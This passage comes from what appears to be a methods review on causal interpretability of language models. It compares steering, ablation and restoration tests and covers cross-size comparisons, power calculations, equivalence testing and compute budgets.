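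Danilov and colleagues reply that the random directions and the SAE units had different kinds of effects. Of the random directions that passed, 69% to 85% had no consistent effect across prompt types, compared with 21% to 26% of the SAE units. No random direction made the model behave more like its default assistant. The first comparison is persuasive, but the second is less so because this effect was rare among the SAE units too. If it were equally common among the random directions, we would expect about three cases in layer 9 and fewer than one in each of the other layers. The SAE units had also passed filters for when they are active, which the random directions had not.

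Joshi and colleagues give a general argument against relying on steering. If steering along a direction changes the model's output as intended, this shows that the direction is a "control handle". But the direction may combine several concepts, or affect the output through a route that the model's normal computation doesn't take.

Two simple networks show why neither test is enough. Let *x* be 1 when a feature is present and 0 when it is absent. The first network has two carriers that both equal *x*. The second has one carrier that equals *x* and a dormant coordinate that is always 0. Each network outputs the larger of its two values.

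| Test | One of two carriers | Dormant coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it when *x* = 1 | Output stays at 1 | Output stays at 1 |
| Push it to 1 when *x* = 0 | Output becomes 1 | Output becomes 1 |
| Delete both coordinates when *x* = 1, then restore this one's normal value | Output returns to 1 | Output stays at 0 |

Deletion and steering give the same results for a coordinate the network uses and for one it doesn't. Restoration distinguishes the two because it returns only the value the network computed. To use restoration, the researcher must know where the other carriers are, or at least remove them as a group. If the other carriers take over only after the main one fails, co-ablation can help find them.

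Because several units may carry the same feature, there is therefore good reason not to ablate them one at a time, but steering still can't replace ablation. The researcher can instead remove the whole direction or group of units at every position that carries the feature. Steering is most informative when it keeps activations within the model's normal range. In a follow-up, Danilov and colleagues steered selected units using only a quarter or half of the average peak activation. They measured how far the activations moved towards those of the assigned roles, and subtracted the movement expected from random SAE units with the same overlap with that direction. This is a much stricter test than checking whether replies changed.

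### Comparing models of different sizes

A comparison across sizes needs every step above in every model, and several further decisions before the results are known.

Researchers should choose the models in advance, since otherwise they can easily report only the sizes that fit a trend. Aamir and Bin Adil limited their main claims about kinds of objection to four models named in their plan and labelled the others exploratory.

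The feature has to be refitted in each model, with similar amounts of data. A noisier fit removes less of the feature, and the researcher can estimate how much by fitting the direction on two separate halves of the data. If each fit has cosine *c* with the true direction and their errors are unrelated, then in a space with many dimensions

$$w_1\cdot w_2 \approx c^2$$

The cosine between directions fitted on two halves of the data estimates how much of the feature is removed by deleting one of those directions. If the cosine is 0.8 in one model and 0.4 in another, the ablation removes about twice as much of the feature in the first model. The estimate can't detect a confound that both halves share.

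The rule for choosing a layer must not give deeper models more chances at a favourable result. Hardy and Padó used layers at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of each model's depth, which gives every model four chances. A researcher could instead choose the best layer on the selection data and test only that one. Picking the most favourable layer on the test data would undo the benefit of either rule.

The strength of the intervention needs a common scale too. For steering, a natural unit is the distance between the average activations of the two classes in the model concerned:

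$$h' = h + k\,\big((\mu_+ - \mu_-)\cdot w\big)\,w$$

Setting *k* = 1 moves an average singular subject to the plural average along *w* in any model. Ablations compared across models should use the same kind of replacement value and be equally complete. When the researcher removes heads or units, matched controls within each model show how much damage an edit of that size usually does.

To separate size from other differences between models, a study should test several sizes within each model family and compare families at the same size. Three sizes in each of two families are a reasonable minimum. If the effect grows with size in both families, differences in their training data can't explain the trend by themselves. If the effect differs more between families than between sizes, as it did in the capitulation results, it is too early to make a claim about size. The final test has to compare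 the magnitudes of the effects rather than their statistical significance.

### How many questions are enough?

The capitulation effects in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B differed by 2.7 points with a standard error of 2.73. If the true difference is 2.7, a study of that size has about a 17% chance of finding it significant at the 5% level. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which requires the difference to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero (1.96 for the significance test plus 0.84 for the power). Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the study needs

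$$\left(\frac{2.8 \times 2.73}{2.7}\right)^2 \approx 8$$

times as many questions. The ablation used 150 questions for the larger model and 97 for the smaller one, so these would have to rise to about 1,200 and 780. If the same share of questions remained usable, the original pool of 568 would have to grow to about 4,500.

The relevant count is the number of questions, because replies to the same question tend to be similar. Four hundred replies to 100 questions contain less information than 400 replies to 400 different questions.

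Using the same questions in both models can reduce the number needed. If the ablation effects on individual questions had a correlation of 0.5 between the models, the increase would be about fourfold instead of eightfold. But the estimated difference of 2.7 is noisy. If the true difference is half as large, the study needs 32 times as many questions. Planning for the smallest difference that would matter is safer than planning for the one a small study happened to find.

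Testing one small and one large model on more questions measures the difference between those two models more precisely, but does not reduce the variation between training runs. Suppose that ablation effects have a standard deviation of 3 points across models of the same size trained from different random starts. The estimated effect of size then has a standard error of at least 3√2 ≈ 4.2 points, regardless of the number of questions. Lowering this minimum requires more training runs at each size, which exist for some small models but rarely for large ones.

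### When can a researcher claim "no effect"?

A non-significant result can mean that the effect is small or that the study is too small to detect a larger one. To claim that an effect is negligible, the researcher needs an equivalence test. Before the experiment, the researcher chooses a margin *m* below which a change would not matter. Two one-sided tests then check whether the effect is greater than −*m* and whether it is less than +*m*. If both are significant at the 5% level, the effect is equivalent to zero for the stated purpose. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −*m* and +*m*.

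The ablation in Llama 3.1 8B changed the flip rate by +1.4 points, and its published 95% interval implies a 90% interval of about −1.5 to +4.3. With a margin of 2 points, the result fails the equivalence test because an increase of more than 2 points remains plausible. It does support the narrower claim that the ablation did not reduce the flip rate by 2 points or more. The result would pass with a margin of 5 points, but that margin is larger than the 4.8-point reduction in Qwen2.5-7B, the study's only clear effect.

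A study can need a large sample to show equivalence even when the true effect is zero. With a 2-point margin, it has 80% power if its standard error is at most about 0.68 points. The ablation in Qwen2.5-1.5B had a standard error of 2.0 points, so it would have needed roughly nine times as many questions to reach that power.

Hardy and Padó's second condition requires that the change in grammatical sentences not differ significantly from the change with random units. A smaller sample makes this easier to satisfy, and so does the strict significance threshold of 0.00025 that they used to correct for multiple tests. Their limit of 0.05 on the average change is closer to the right test, but the whole confidence interval should fall within that limit, not just the average.

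The same method can support a claim that two models have similar effects. For the two Qwen models, the 90% interval for the difference runs from about −1.8 to +7.2 points, well beyond a 2-point margin, so the data don't show that the effects are similar either.

Even a successful equivalence test shows only that the behaviour survives the intervention, which other carriers or compensation could also explain.

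### Is the full design too expensive?

Small teams have a serious objection to requiring ablation, because it can take more compute than they have. Lack of compute kept Aamir and Bin Adil from ablating their largest model. Steering can also take a lot of compute. Danilov and colleagues analysed 529 SAE units using 72 steered replies for each, or about 38,000 in total, from a 4-billion-parameter model.

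Confirming a candidate feature can take much less computation than finding it. For example, a study of a 70-billion-parameter model might use 1,000 prompts of 200 tokens and run each prompt 100 times for the ablations, random controls, restoration and unrelated tasks. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so the total is about 2.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. Hardware that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in about eight hours, though a model of this size may need several processors to fit in memory. Generating long replies, repeating searches or training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would take far more computation.

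Researchers can also do the steps in order and stop when a candidate feature fails one. A candidate that fails on held-out prompts doesn't need an ablation, and one whose ablation does no more damage than random controls doesn't need a test in five other models. Researchers can find mistakes in the method quickly on a small model, since the whole analysis of GPT-2 small in *From Correlation to Cause* took about 20 minutes on an ordinary processor. If they can't do the later steps, they can make a narrower claim.

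### What each kind of evidence permits

The table assumes that the researcher used one set of data to select the feature and another to test it. Every claim applies only to the kinds of input tested.

| Evidence | Strongest claim |
|---|---|
| A probe beats chance and known confounds | The property is readable in this layer |
| Steering changes the behaviour more than equally strong pushes along matched random directions | The direction can control the behaviour |
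| Copying the feature's value from another prompt changes the behaviour to match | Setting the feature is sufficient to change the behaviour |
| Ablation does more damage than matched controls, but a new probe still recovers the feature | The model is sensitive to the part removed |
| Ablation does more damage than matched controls, new probes fail, two replacement values agree and unrelated behaviour survives | The information removed is necessary for the behaviour |
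| All of the previous row, and restoring the feature's normal value repairs the behaviour | This model causally uses the feature |
| The interval for the ablation effect includes zero and extends beyond the margin | None about whether the model uses the feature |
| The interval lies within the margin and new probes fail | The behaviour doesn't need this information in this layer |
| The effect is significant in a small model and not in a large one | None about a difference between them |
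| The interval for the difference between two comparable effects excludes zero | The ablation affects these two models differently |
| Several sizes and families meet the conditions for causal use, and the differences between their effects lie within the margin | The finding holds across the sizes and families tested |
| The effect changes with size in several families, by more than it varies between training runs | The effect depends on size in those families |
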